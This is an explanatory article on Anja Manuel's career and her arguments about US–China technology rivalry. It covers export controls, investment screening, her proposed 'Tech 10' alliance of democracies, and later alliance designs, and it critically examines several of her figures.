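# Anja Manuel on US–China technology rivalry and an alliance of technology democracies

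## Who Anja Manuel is and which policy tools are in dispute

Anja Manuel is an American foreign-policy adviser and former State Department official who writes about competition between the United States and China in technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and telecommunications. Since 2018 she has argued that Washington should compete mainly by investing at home and acting together with other democracies, and should restrict trade, investment and research with China only in a few sensitive fields. In 2018 many in Washington worried that Chinese companies were buying, copying or stealing American technology. By July 2026, in *China's New Technology Trap*, Manuel was describing how China was moving ahead in several advanced industries and taking steps to keep more of its technology at home.

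### Career and present posts

Manuel began as an investment banker at Salomon Brothers in London and later practised law at WilmerHale. From 2005 to 2007 she was special assistant to Nicholas Burns, then the State Department's under secretary for political affairs. She worked there on Asia policy, according to her current biography, the Aspen Security Forum's *Anja Manuel*, or on South Asia policy, according to an older one attached to her TEDx talk *How to Win the Technology Race with China*. The narrower description fits her later book, *This Brave New World: India, China, and the United States* (2016).

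In 2009 Manuel founded a consulting firm with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Stephen Hadley, the former national security adviser, according to Adweek's *What Is the RiceHadley Group?* Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, joined later, and the firm is now called RiceHadleyGatesManuel. By its own account, it helps companies expand in markets including China, Vietnam and India, and advises them on the national-security problems of selling sophisticated technology abroad. Its clients therefore have a stake in the rules she writes about.

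Manuel is also executive director of the Aspen Strategy Group, a nonpartisan programme in which officials, executives and scholars discuss national security, and of the Aspen Security Forum, its public conference. She took over from Burns, who left to become ambassador to China; the Aspen Institute announced the change in December 2021. *Anja Manuel*, her page at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), lists both posts and her continuing role at the firm, along with her commentary up to September 2026. She taught at Stanford from 2009 to 2019 and has taught there again since 2024. She also sits on an advisory board at Applied Materials, which makes machinery for chip factories, and formerly served on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

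### Four tools and an invented chip company

Most disputes over technology policy toward China concern one of four legal instruments, which are easy to confuse. Suppose an American company called Larch designs AI chips. It has customers in China, a Chinese fund wants to buy shares in it, and some Californian venture capitalists want to finance its rival in Shanghai.

Larch's sales fall under export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under a law that President Trump signed in August 2018. If the rules restrict sales of Larch's best chip to China, Larch needs a licence to ship it there, even to a reputable customer. The rules also cover resale, which is hard to police. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, recently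 faced questions in Congress over allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. According to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026), he answered that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. That denial depends on what Nvidia believed, and a seller usually knows much less about who ends up with the hardware than about its own customer.

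The Entity List restricts exports by buyer instead of by product. It names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence, so if Larch's customer is on it, Larch needs a licence even for an ordinary part that other Chinese companies can buy freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese names: the public security bureau of the Xinjiang region, 19 bodies under it, and eight companies. The companies included Hikvision, which makes cameras, and Megvii, which developed the facial-recognition software Face++. The bureau cited their part in the repression and surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities, so the list serves foreign-policy aims as well as military ones. For most goods, the bureau set a presumption that it would refuse a licence. The interagency committee in charge of the list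 can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

Manuel accepts this tool but dislikes broad uses of it. *Compete, Contest and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2019) discussed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that Commerce listed in May 2019. It treated worries about Huawei in American 5G networks as legitimate, but argued that the listing also hurt American companies, without a good security reason, by cutting Huawei off from Intel's chips and Google's Android operating system. The paper, dated 17 October 2019, also suggested listing firms that materially support the abuses against Uighurs, which Commerce had started doing eight days earlier.

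The Chinese fund that wants Larch shares faces inbound investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies or stakes in them. The American reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Until 2018 it could examine only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. A fund that took 8 per cent of Larch, with a right to see its unpublished technical data, would probably have escaped review.

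Congress closed that gap in August 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). The act gave the committee power over certain non-controlling investments, including those in critical technologies and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS Reform Legislation Signed into Law with New Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The act also made some filings mandatory, with civil penalties for companies that fail to report. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* describes it as the most comprehensive revision of the process since 2007. The Treasury's final regulations followed in February 2020.

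The deals under review can be small. In April 2024 HieFo, a photonics company in California, bought the digital chip business of a firm called Emcore, including a factory. Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026) gives the price as $2.92 million. On 2 January 2026, almost two years after the purchase, President Trump ordered HieFo to give the business up. The stated concern, according to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026), was Chinese control of HieFo. Because HieFo had bought the business outright, the committee could have reached this deal under the old law too. FIRRMA matters for purchases of smaller ownership stakes and for deals involving data. Among the earlier interventions that WITA (2019) lists is a demand that a Chinese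 company give up its control of Grindr, a gay dating app. Grindr holds intimate information about its users, and FIRRMA treats sensitive personal data as a reason for review.

Manuel and her co-authors called FIRRMA a commendable start but too broad in some respects. They wrote that it defined "critical technologies" very widely and required reviews of investment from every country, including NATO allies that raise no security concern. They proposed a standing panel of scientists and business people to advise on which technologies need protection and to keep that advice current. The panel would help only if its members could agree, and the business members would often have a financial stake in what it advised.

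Outbound investment restrictions could affect the Californians who want to back Larch's rival in Shanghai. These restrictions bar a country's investors from funding certain companies abroad or require them to report doing so. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has had such a rule in force since 2 January 2025. It covers chips, quantum technology and AI in China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* (2024). Manuel had raised the underlying question more than six years earlier in *Chinese Tech Isn't the Enemy* (2018), an article for *The Atlantic*. She had visited an AI laboratory in Beijing whose founder ran investment funds with many American backers, and she asked whether the U.S. government should stop Americans from investing in his funds so that none of their money reached Face++.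 She left the question open.

### Decoupling and de-risking

Since about 2018, people in Washington have mostly argued about how far all these rules should go under the heading of decoupling, which means deliberately cutting all or much of the trade, investment and research ties between two economies. Firstpost traces the word's rise to Donald Trump's first term and recalls his remark in May 2020 that "We could cut off the whole relationship." Most of the policy debate has been about partial separation, and the vagueness of that idea is itself a problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found little clarity or consensus on whether a partial separation would sever 15 per cent of technological ties or 85 per cent, or on which technologies it would include.

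De-risking, the milder idea, means reducing dependence and leakage in sensitive sectors while leaving other ties in place. CSIS's *A Closer Look at De-risking* credits this use of the word to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in March 2023, though South China Morning Post's *Western de-risking China without decoupling makes little sense and only aggravates tensions* says she used it that January. In her March speech, she said that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, according to DW's *Von der Leyen outlines EU's position on China* (2023). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took up the term on 27 April. The Lowy Institute's *Economic diplomacy duelling d words delineate China* describes this as the bridge between the American and European positions. The G7 leaders adopted the term in Hiroshima in May.

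Some doubt that the two ideas differ in practice. The South China Morning Post piece gives the example of Apple, which by some estimates makes at least 95 per cent of its iPhones, AirPods and Macs in China and earns about a fifth of its revenue there. Such a company cannot easily sell off the risky part of its China business and keep the rest.

In her 2018 and 2019 articles, Manuel argued for protecting a short list of technologies, at a time when Washington was moving toward wider restrictions. Readers today may recognise this idea as "de-risking", but she wrote before diplomats adopted that term, so it would be wrong to attribute it to her in those years.

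### The 2018 *Atlantic* article

She first made it in *Chinese Tech Isn't the Enemy*, published in The Atlantic on 1 August 2018, less than two weeks before FIRRMA became law. The article opens with her tour of the Beijing laboratories, where rows of researchers in their twenties reminded her of Silicon Valley. Much of their work struck her as harmless, such as the bicycle-sharing service Mobike and the online teaching platform VIPKid. An exception was Face++, which people can use to sort photographs but which the Chinese security services also used to pick out supposed "troublemakers" on the street. Its developer went onto the Entity List fourteen months after the article appeared.

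Washington was already tightening its limits on Chinese investment. By Manuel's count, CFIUS blocked or discouraged about 20 Chinese deals in 2017. Chinese direct investment fell by 35 per cent that year, and Chinese mergers and acquisitions in the United States fell by 90 per cent. She attributed the fall to the American crackdown, but that is probably only part of the explanation, since in late 2016 Beijing had tightened its own limits on money leaving China.

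Manuel thought that the United States, after years of doing too little, now risked overcorrecting by cutting off so much cooperation that it would hurt itself more than China. She accepted the charge that China stole intellectual property and the aim of slowing its military.

The best of her several reasons concerned hardware. Shenzhen, in southern China, led the world in turning designs for robots and drones into products, and Chinese investors in American start-ups often brought access to its factories. One American entrepreneur estimated that a week of product design there achieved as much as four weeks in America. On research, she conceded that work done at Google's and Microsoft's Chinese laboratories might leak to the state, and wanted the companies to guard against this with staff controls and better cybersecurity. She thought a ban would achieve little, because Washington could not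 stop Google's large AI team in Europe from working with Chinese colleagues. Similarly, she argued that building 5G networks would take suppliers from many countries, including China, and that if America acted alone, the world would adopt somebody else's standards.

An unnamed senior executive at an American semiconductor company told Manuel that sales in China taught American firms what a changing market wanted, and that splitting the market would only harden China's desire for self-reliance. Huang made a similar argument to Congress in 2026, warning that restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market, ChinaTechNews reported. Both men work for companies with a commercial interest in selling chips. They may still be right, but their argument would be more convincing with support from someone without that interest. The *Atlantic* article relies mostly on anecdotes,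 a couple of outside analysts and Manuel's own visit. It contains no estimate of what the United States would lose from broad restrictions, or of what the Chinese military gained from the ties she wanted to keep. Without both estimates, the claim that America would fare worse is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

Manuel recommended narrower American rules and a joint response with other countries. She wanted the United States to closely examine Chinese investments that seek technology useful to China's military, instead of discouraging all Chinese investment, and to vet Chinese students for links to intelligence services, instead of scaring most of them away. She also wanted to offer the most promising graduates work visas so that they would stay. Europe, Japan and South Korea had the same complaints about Chinese theft and trade practices, so she thought America could lead them in a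 united front.

The narrow half of this is difficult to carry out, as her own example shows. She wanted to "snip the few bad strands" in an otherwise good web of innovation, but in the Beijing laboratory the same people were involved with both the good and the bad. Its founder was a Taiwanese national with an American education and deep ties to both countries, and Americans had put money into funds that supported both shared bicycles and state surveillance. A rule aimed at Face++ would have had to distinguish between investments within those funds, or it would have affected the bicycles too. Much dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, poses the same problem, often within a single product.

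The article covered the broad half in barely more than a sentence. It did not specify which countries would join, what they would do together or how they would settle their differences. Manuel gave her first detailed answer only in October 2019, when she proposed a group of ten technology powers that she called the Tech 10.

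## Her 2019 plan for competing with China and the proposed Tech 10

Manuel used the name "Tech 10" in a TEDx talk in Palo Alto on 24 May 2019. She developed the idea that October in a Stanford paper, *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*. Her co-authors were Pavneet Singh, who had managed economic relations with China and India at the White House, and Thompson Paine, a technology executive who had served with the State Department in Beijing. The Aspen Strategy Group published a shorter version of the paper in early 2020, with some corrections and a slightly harder tone.

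Under the three-part plan, the United States would contest Chinese misconduct with narrow restrictions, compete by spending more on research and talent and by organising its allies, and collaborate with China where security was not at risk. Manuel and her co-authors put the Tech 10 under "compete", although half of its work would have consisted of restrictions.

### How technology reaches China

Manuel and colleagues first described how China obtains Western technology. Some methods are illegal, mainly hacking and industrial espionage. Many others are legal, including buying stakes in start-ups, recruiting engineers and students, mining openly published research, and forming partnerships with universities. The group also counted as legal China's pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of doing business there. About a third of American companies named this pressure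 as a concern in 2013 and 2017. Manuel and colleagues also credited companies such as the drone maker DJI with real innovation, which no American restriction could prevent.

They feared three consequences if the United States lost its lead. China's military could gain an edge, especially in AI and anti-satellite weapons. Beijing could sell its AI surveillance systems to more dictators and use nominally private companies such as Huawei to spy on Western countries or control their power plants. Cyberwar and unregulated autonomous weapons could also become more common, because Washington had not led in setting rules for them.

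China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, has ten priority sectors. Manuel and her co-authors chose three technologies in which they thought Chinese dominance would do the most damage. American companies were ahead in semiconductors. China used half of the world's chips, but Chinese companies made only about 3 per cent of them. China was several years ahead in building 5G networks, and Huawei charged up to 35 per cent less than Ericsson or Nokia for equipment of similar quality. In AI, China had the data of 800 million internet users, weak privacy rules and heavy government investment. The three fields also support one another, since AI needs advanced chips and 5G would connect power grids and self-driving cars.

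Some of the paper's numbers are unreliable. Citing a private commission, the authors wrote that Chinese-sponsored espionage cost American companies $180 billion to $540 billion a year. They conceded in an endnote that critics disputed the commission's estimates. The range equals 1 to 3 per cent of American GDP in 2015, so it looks more like an assumption than a count of losses. They also wrote that China aimed to make 70 per cent of the world's semiconductors by 2025. In the 2020 version, Manuel and colleagues corrected this to 70 per cent of China's own demand, which is about half as much.

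The worst error is the claim by Manuel and colleagues that Chinese venture capital investments in the United States reached $72 billion in 2015, or 16 per cent of the American total. They cited Brown and Singh's *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a study for a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. But in that study, $72 billion is the value of all American technology venture deals that year. Deals with at least one Chinese investor came to $11.5 billion, the source of the 16 per cent figure, and the Chinese investors themselves put in only about $3 billion to $4 billion. Their share was around 5 per cent, and the paper overstated the sum roughly twentyfold.

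A quick check would have caught this error. If $72 billion were 16 per cent of the market, total American and foreign investment would have been $450 billion in a single year, but Brown and Singh counted $372 billion from January 2010 to October 2017. Singh co-wrote both documents, and Manuel had described the figure correctly in her May talk, as Chinese participation in 10 to 16 per cent of venture deals. The 2020 version omits the figure.

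Even the correct figure shows only that Chinese investors had access to start-ups. MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018) objected that Brown and Singh had inferred technology transfer from China's motives, with almost no evidence of how a minority investor would carry it out. They had also wrongly described Hax, a programme for hardware start-ups, as a Chinese venture firm that took part in nearly half of the Chinese deals from 2014 to 2016. European entrepreneurs founded and ran Hax, with money from a global venture firm. The critic was not disinterested, since he had worked with the founder of another fund in the study, but the mistake about Hax is easy to verify. He also agreed that Washington would probably need new controls. The risk is real because investors can sometimes see a company's unpublished technical data, but neither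 the study nor the 2019 paper measured how much technology China had gained this way.

### Narrow restrictions and the Huawei example

Manuel and her colleagues thought the Trump administration had never made clear what it was protecting and why, and they wanted the expert panel on critical technologies to settle this. They then wanted the administration to punish specific firms or sectors for specific offences. Besides the Entity List, they suggested sanctions under emergency economic powers, cases under a 1930 trade law against unfair imports, and complaints to the World Trade Organization. Such complaints had achieved little on technology, partly, they believed, because American companies were reluctant to have their government fight for them. They also proposed personal sanctions on Chinese officials responsible for abuses against the Uighurs, under an American human-rights law called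 the Global Magnitsky Act.

Huawei was their example of a restriction that went too far. They accepted its exclusion from American 5G networks but objected to cutting off its access to Intel's chips and Google's Android. The law already allowed for this distinction, but the paper blurs it by attributing the loss of the American 5G market to the Entity List, which only limits what Huawei can buy. A separate executive order, signed by President Trump in the same week of May 2019, dealt with foreign equipment in American networks.

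The distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect networks in the United States. But Manuel and her co-authors also worried about Huawei's cheap 5G equipment in many other countries, and keeping the company out of America doesn't address that. Cutting off its components might have slowed it down everywhere. They did not say whether that would have been worth the lost American sales. By 2020 Manuel and colleagues were less certain about Android, writing that cutting it off "arguably" did not involve national security. They also wrote that FIRRMA needed to be "refined and strengthened", whereas in October they had called it over-broad.

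Singh's earlier work with Brown raises a more serious problem for narrow controls. They argued that American export controls and investment reviews depend on telling military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and that this was becoming harder. The image recognition in a shopping app can also track people, and virtual reality for games had become about as sophisticated as that in military simulators. A panel could list "AI" and cover nearly everything, or list particular military products and miss the commercial software they rely on. Manuel and her co-authors offered the panel as the answer but gave it no test for deciding such cases.

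### Research money, moonshots and students

The most expensive part of the plan was an increase in federal research funding. Manuel and colleagues noted that this funding had fallen from a peak of almost 2 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.7 per cent. They wanted to raise it to at least 1 per cent over time, which they called "an increase of approximately $200 billion".

The $200 billion is roughly the new total, not the increase. American GDP was $21.54 trillion in 2019, according to NCSES, the government's centre for science statistics, and one per cent of that is $215 billion. Going from 0.7 to 1 per cent would add about $65 billion. The centre puts the actual 2019 share at 0.63 per cent, so the gap was closer to $80 billion. An extra $200 billion would have taken federal research to about 1.6 per cent of GDP, not far below the level of the space race. In the 2020 version, Manuel and colleagues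 changed "increase of" to "increase to". They kept a note calling the increase enormous and suggesting that cuts to old weapons systems could pay for some of it. The corrected proposal would still raise the research budget by about half, but it is much less far-fetched than the original wording made it seem.

The authors wanted agencies to spend the money on materials, advanced chips and other costly or risky work that private investors were not funding. They also proposed a government fund that would match private investment in these fields. Laboratories would compete for grants, and those that produced results would get more funding.

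The US government has come no closer to the 1 per cent goal. Federally funded research was 0.62 per cent of GDP in 2023, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). The funding grew by almost 9 per cent after inflation between 2019 and 2023, as figures in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* show, but the economy grew slightly faster. Gowder reports another official count, which puts federal research spending at about $194 billion in fiscal year 2025. That is almost the $200 billion in the 2020 version, but the economy has grown, and 1 per cent of GDP was already $277 billion in 2023.

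The politics have also become less favorable to the proposal. President Trump asked for deep cuts to science funding for fiscal 2026, but Congress rejected most of them in bills he signed on 3 February 2026, according to Agarwal's *Congress Wraps Up FY26 Science and Education Funding Bills*. In April the White House requested another sharp cut for 2027, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

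Manuel and her co-authors also wanted the government to choose a few ambitious "moonshot" projects and pay universities, laboratories and companies to work on them together. Their examples were a quantum supercomputer and artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They did not define AGI or give a budget or date. In their view, one advantage of moonshots was that they could better override public concerns after setbacks. For AGI that advantage is questionable, because some of the concerns might be justified. They wanted the Tech 10 to work on international norms for the safe use of AI, but they did not make the AGI moonshot depend on those norms. The 2020 version keeps the moonshots but omits the examples.

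On talent, they proposed more H-1B visas for skilled workers, longer work visas for foreign graduates, and money for schools that made computer science a core subject. They also wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, a body of scientists that advised lawmakers until Republicans cut its funding in the 1990s.

Chinese students were the hardest case, because they were both a source of talent and a possible route for leaks. Manuel and colleagues opposed banning them. They proposed instead to bar students from "countries of concern" from certain research topics, punish anyone caught spying, and warn Chinese students about blackmail by their own government. They argued that most Chinese students wanted to stay in America. Brown and Singh had written the year before that nearly all Chinese science graduates would take their skills home, because they lacked visas to remain.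 These claims can both be true, since a student may want to stay but not be allowed to. That would support Manuel's case for longer visas, because the United States would be sending the skills to China by making graduates leave. But Brown and Singh cited no data for "nearly all", so their claim is a weak basis for policy in either direction.

### What to share with China

In the third and shortest part of the plan, Manuel and her colleagues rejected talk of a "new Cold War" and wanted to work with China on clean technology and some health technologies. Cheap Chinese solar panels, for instance, had already made solar power cheaper in the United States. They did not discuss whether this might make the country dependent on Chinese suppliers. They also welcomed private Chinese investment that passed American screening. Such investment had fallen by about 90 per cent from $49 billion in 2016,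 and they thought it short-sighted to turn all of it away. They did not discuss American investment in China, which Manuel had raised in 2018 and later returned to.

Manuel had gone further in her talk five months earlier, suggesting cooperation on non-military uses of AI and "even some semiconductors". By October, AI and chips were two of the three technologies she most wanted to keep China from dominating, and she no longer offered either as an example of cooperation. The later position fits the rest of the paper better, because Manuel and her co-authors compared AI to electricity or the steam engine, and a technology that general is hard to share for civilian purposes only.

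### The Tech 10

The ten founding members were to be the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Israel, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. More countries could join later if they accepted the same standards. Manuel and colleagues compared the effort to building the United Nations and other international institutions after the Second World War. The comparison is imperfect because the United Nations included the Soviet Union from the start, while the Tech 10 would begin with countries that already shared values.

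For defence, the group's members would have shared intelligence and coordinated narrow export controls, investment restrictions and cybersecurity. They would also have exchanged information on supply chains and on who could invest in critical infrastructure. For research, they could have pooled money and scientists for basic work on advanced AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. Working groups with companies and universities would have started to draft norms for the safe use of AI and other new technologies.

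Ministries of technology, defence and intelligence would jointly lead the meetings, and trade and foreign ministries would join when needed. The United States has no technology ministry, so under the plan the president's chief science adviser could fill that role. In the 2020 version, Manuel and colleagues assigned the work to ministries of defence, intelligence and trade. That was probably an improvement, since trade ministries often issue export licences. The plan had no secretariat, budget or voting rule, and later proposals developed the working groups further. The plan also didn't specify what would happen if members disagreed about what "narrow" meant. Germany, Japan and South Korea all sell a great deal to China, and each would have its own industries to protect.

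The list of members fits the paper's priorities poorly. It left out Sweden and Finland, the home countries of Ericsson and Nokia, which the paper named as the alternatives to Huawei. It also left out the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which Manuel had named in her talk as one of the places where factories make American-designed chips. Taiwan's disputed status would have made its membership awkward, but Taiwan and the Netherlands are two of the governments that a group coordinating chip controls most needs. France and Germany could not have represented the rest of Europe, and CFR later pointed out that the European Union, not its member states, holds most of the powers over digital policy.

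It was unclear whether China could join. Manuel said in May that it "wouldn't be excluded" if it accepted high standards. At that stage she described the Tech 10 mainly as a group that would set norms, for instance on gene editing, cyberwar and robots in war. Including China makes sense for that purpose, because rules on military robots achieve little if China ignores them. The group gained its defensive agenda in October, and China could hardly join a body whose members shared intelligence about it and planned export controls against it. The October paper leaves membership open to any country that meets the standards, but it does not mention China as a candidate.

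The two ideas can fit together if China is allowed to adopt the norms without joining the group, or if separate bodies handle norms and controls. Manuel did not make either distinction in 2019. In the talk she also said that "the world" would set the standards, but under the plan ten governments would write the first draft and ask China to accept it.

### Did American limits send Chinese money to India?

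The paper's main evidence for coordinating restrictions is that investment blocked in one country goes to another. Manuel and colleagues wrote that Chinese investment in Indian technology companies had spiked since Washington made it harder for China to invest in the United States. They cited the *Financial Times*, which reported that Chinese investment in Indian start-ups rose from $600 million in 2016 to $5.5 billion in 2018. They said the same had happened in Germany until it tightened its rules in late 2018, but gave no figures.

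Chinese investment in Indian start-ups did rise, but the timing does not fit the explanation very well. Entrackr, an Indian news site that covers start-ups, gives similar totals and adds the year in between: $668 million in 2016, close to $3 billion in 2017 and $5.6 billion in 2018. FIRRMA became law only in August 2018, when much of the rise had already happened. American officials were discouraging Chinese deals before that, so they may have diverted some of the money. But the venture figures in Brown and Singh show no matching fall in the United States, where funding rounds with Chinese investors were worth about $6 billion in 2016 and about the same in the first ten months of 2017, while Chinese investment in Indian start-ups more than quadrupled.

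There were other reasons to invest in India. Brookings dates the influx of Chinese capital to 2014, well before the American crackdown. The South China Morning Post mentions India's affordable labour and strong growth, as well as a slowdown in start-up deals within China. Some of the money went into AI, but much of it went into consumer goods, food services, logistics and retail, investments that do not make up for losing access to American chip designers.

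The general argument for coordination would have been a better basis for the Tech 10 than the example of Indian start-ups. If Washington forbids a sale and a German or Japanese company makes it instead, the American company loses business and China still gets the technology. Brown and Singh had already written that export controls need allies' agreement to be effective, and that getting it is slow and uncertain.

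India tightened its foreign investment rules without a Tech 10, as Germany had. The April 2020 change was meant to curb opportunistic takeovers, and Indian start-ups have since largely moved away from Chinese venture capital, according to Scroll.in. Governments that share Washington's worries may tighten their rules on their own, so a technology alliance should be judged by whether it can persuade those that don't.

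## The technology alliance from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, others proposed groups much like the Tech 10. The British government called for a "Democracy 10" to work on 5G and related issues. In *Foreign Affairs*, Jared Cohen, then a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, described a "T-12" of "techno-democracies", meaning technologically advanced democracies. Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues (2020) published the most detailed design that October in *Common Code*, a joint project of CNAS and research institutes in Germany and Japan.

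### Who should join, and how formally

CNAS (2021) listed the T-12 as Manuel's ten countries plus Finland and Sweden, the home countries of Nokia and Ericsson. The list still left out the Netherlands and Taiwan. Cohen and Fontaine named those two only as possible later members, and hoped the group would have about 20 members within five years, perhaps including Brazil and Kenya.

Rasser and colleagues kept eight of Manuel's ten proposed members, dropped Israel and India, and added Italy and the Netherlands. The European Union would have a seat but no vote. They left out India because of its tradition of non-alignment, and because Indian officials had suggested in informal conversations in March 2020 that it would not want to be a founding member. If that was right, India would not have joined Manuel's Tech 10 as a founder either.

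All three designs gave the alliance largely the same tasks, including sharing information, coordinating export controls, pooling research money and writing norms for new technologies. They differed more in how the alliance would be run. Cohen and Fontaine wanted an informal group like the G7, without a large secretariat. Rasser and colleagues also rejected a treaty, but they proposed a small permanent staff, quarterly meetings of senior officials and a yearly summit. Each member would have one vote and decisions would need consensus, so any of the ten countries could block a measure. Manuel's 2019 plan had not specified any of these arrangements.

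*Common Code* also had a clearer first target than Manuel's plan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States made 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, so Rasser and colleagues wanted members to align their controls on selling it to China. To offset the cost to exporters, they suggested that members jointly finance new chip factories, at $10 billion to $20 billion each. Manuel proposed joint research but no comparable compensation for countries that gave up sales.

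### Groups that change with the subject

By February 2021 Manuel no longer wanted a new international organisation. In an interview with The Wire China she still spoke of a "Tech 10" and said that Rasser and Fontaine had called for one too, although their proposals had other names and other members. She suggested instead that senior officials, technology leaders and academics meet behind closed doors, in working groups whose members depended on the subject. A group on AI standards might emphasise Britain, the United States, Canada, Israel and India, while a semiconductor group might consist of the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

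The second list suits chips much better than the 2019 list of ten. Larch, the invented Californian chip designer, might license part of its design from Arm in Britain and have the chip made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. The factory would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from ASML in the Netherlands, and other tools from Japan. Alina Polyakova, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, put TSMC's share of chip manufacturing at 70 per cent in 2026 and described ASML as a virtual monopolist in the machines for the most advanced chips.

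Washington could try to slow Larch's rival in Shanghai by forbidding American firms to sell tools to Chinese factories, but the factories could turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers. If those governments also forbade sales, the rival could send its design to Taiwan or South Korea for manufacture. Each of these governments has to take part because any of them can undo much of what the others have done. Australia and India, both on the 2019 list, had no such power over advanced chips. The informal setting also makes Taiwan easier to include, because its officials can attend a closed meeting without anyone settling whether it is a state.

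A semiconductor group would ask Taiwan to take more risk than the other members, though. Manuel noted that TSMC's advanced factories are on the coast facing mainland China, and she wondered whether further limits on TSMC's sales to China might lead Beijing to "quarantine or strangle" Taiwan to get the chips. She did not say what the other members would give Taiwan in return.

### Supply chains and university research

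Manuel was relaxed about most supply chains. She thought that assembling iPhones and similar devices at Foxconn was "probably okay", but that chips and motherboards for the defence supply chain should come from the United States or its allies.

This line leaves two gaps. A chip from TSMC would meet her rule and still come from a factory that China could blockade. Rasser and colleagues addressed this by proposing that members build advanced factories in several countries. Her answer also left out raw materials. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and forced the United States to retreat on parts of its trade and export-control policy. Rush Doshi, a former White House official for China and Taiwan, drew attention to this in a speech reported in Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must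 Build Allied Scale* (2026). After China cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010, Japan invested in mines in Australia and elsewhere, according to CEPA.

On research, Manuel drew on a report that she, Arthur Bienenstock and others had written in autumn 2020 for the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego. The United States carried out only about a quarter of the world's research and development, she told The Wire China, and Chinese scientists were its most frequent foreign collaborators. She wanted to keep basic research open and concentrate on a few risks:

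- Intelligence agencies, not universities, should decide which visa applicants are a threat.
- The government should classify highly sensitive dual-use research and move it from universities to national laboratories, which are better at vetting staff.
- Universities should enforce their rules on conflicts of interest and check foreign-funded projects more carefully.
- Universities should regularly train staff and students in what counts as an improper collaboration, and warn them that spying can lead to prison.

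Manuel called the proposal on classified research "a little controversial". In 2019 she and her co-authors had wanted to bar students from certain countries from working on certain topics, whereas the later proposal would move those topics off campus. This would be fairer to Chinese students but would also shut out many other researchers. The government would have to recognise a sensitive project early enough to move it, yet Manuel said in the same interview that military and civilian technology were increasingly hard to tell apart.

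She wanted Europe, Australia, Japan and South Korea to apply similar criteria. Otherwise, a laboratory that loses its American partner could look for one in Munich or Melbourne, which is the same problem as with chip tools. This may be one of the easier things for allies to agree on, since shared guidelines cost little and don't reduce anyone's sales. *Common Code* contains a similar proposal.

### The case against a small club

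Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and a former State Department official, raised an early objection to these clubs in *How Should Democracies Confront China’s Digital Rise?* He wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations soon after Joe Biden won the 2020 election.

He thought the agenda was too broad. Keeping chip technology from China is a job for intelligence and export-control officials, while opposing digital surveillance is mostly a job for diplomats. Governments have limited time for either, and he expected that a club attempting both would do neither well. He also pointed out that a club of ten or twelve rich democracies would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, whose choices will help or hinder China in their own regions. He suggested repairing relations between old allies first, or building a broader and less formal coalition.

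Manuel's working groups would partly address the first objection, because the chip group could discuss lithography without first agreeing on facial recognition. But the United States and Britain are in both of her examples, and a few senior officials would still have to staff every group.

The groups do less for the swing states. Manuel's proposal would allow Indonesia to join a group on telecoms, but her two examples contain only rich economies and India. A government choosing a 5G network also needs equipment it can afford, which may matter more to it than a seat in a group. Rasser and colleagues proposed that members pool development money for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, which answers Feldstein better than flexible membership does.

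Manuel's AI group had no member from the European Union, which was then preparing its own AI law. The five countries might have agreed on standards faster without the EU, but their companies would still have had to follow European rules to sell there. At the launch of *Common Code*, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020), the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake warned that "peeling off" individual EU countries could weaken Europe's common position. Her concern matters less for chip tools, because national governments issue export licences and the Dutch can act on their own.

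### What governments built

Fontaine said at the same event that an alliance of technology democracies could form whoever won the 2020 election. Neither Biden nor Trump founded such an alliance, but both built narrower coalitions. So many people had promoted the idea by then that it would be wrong to credit Manuel with any of these coalitions.

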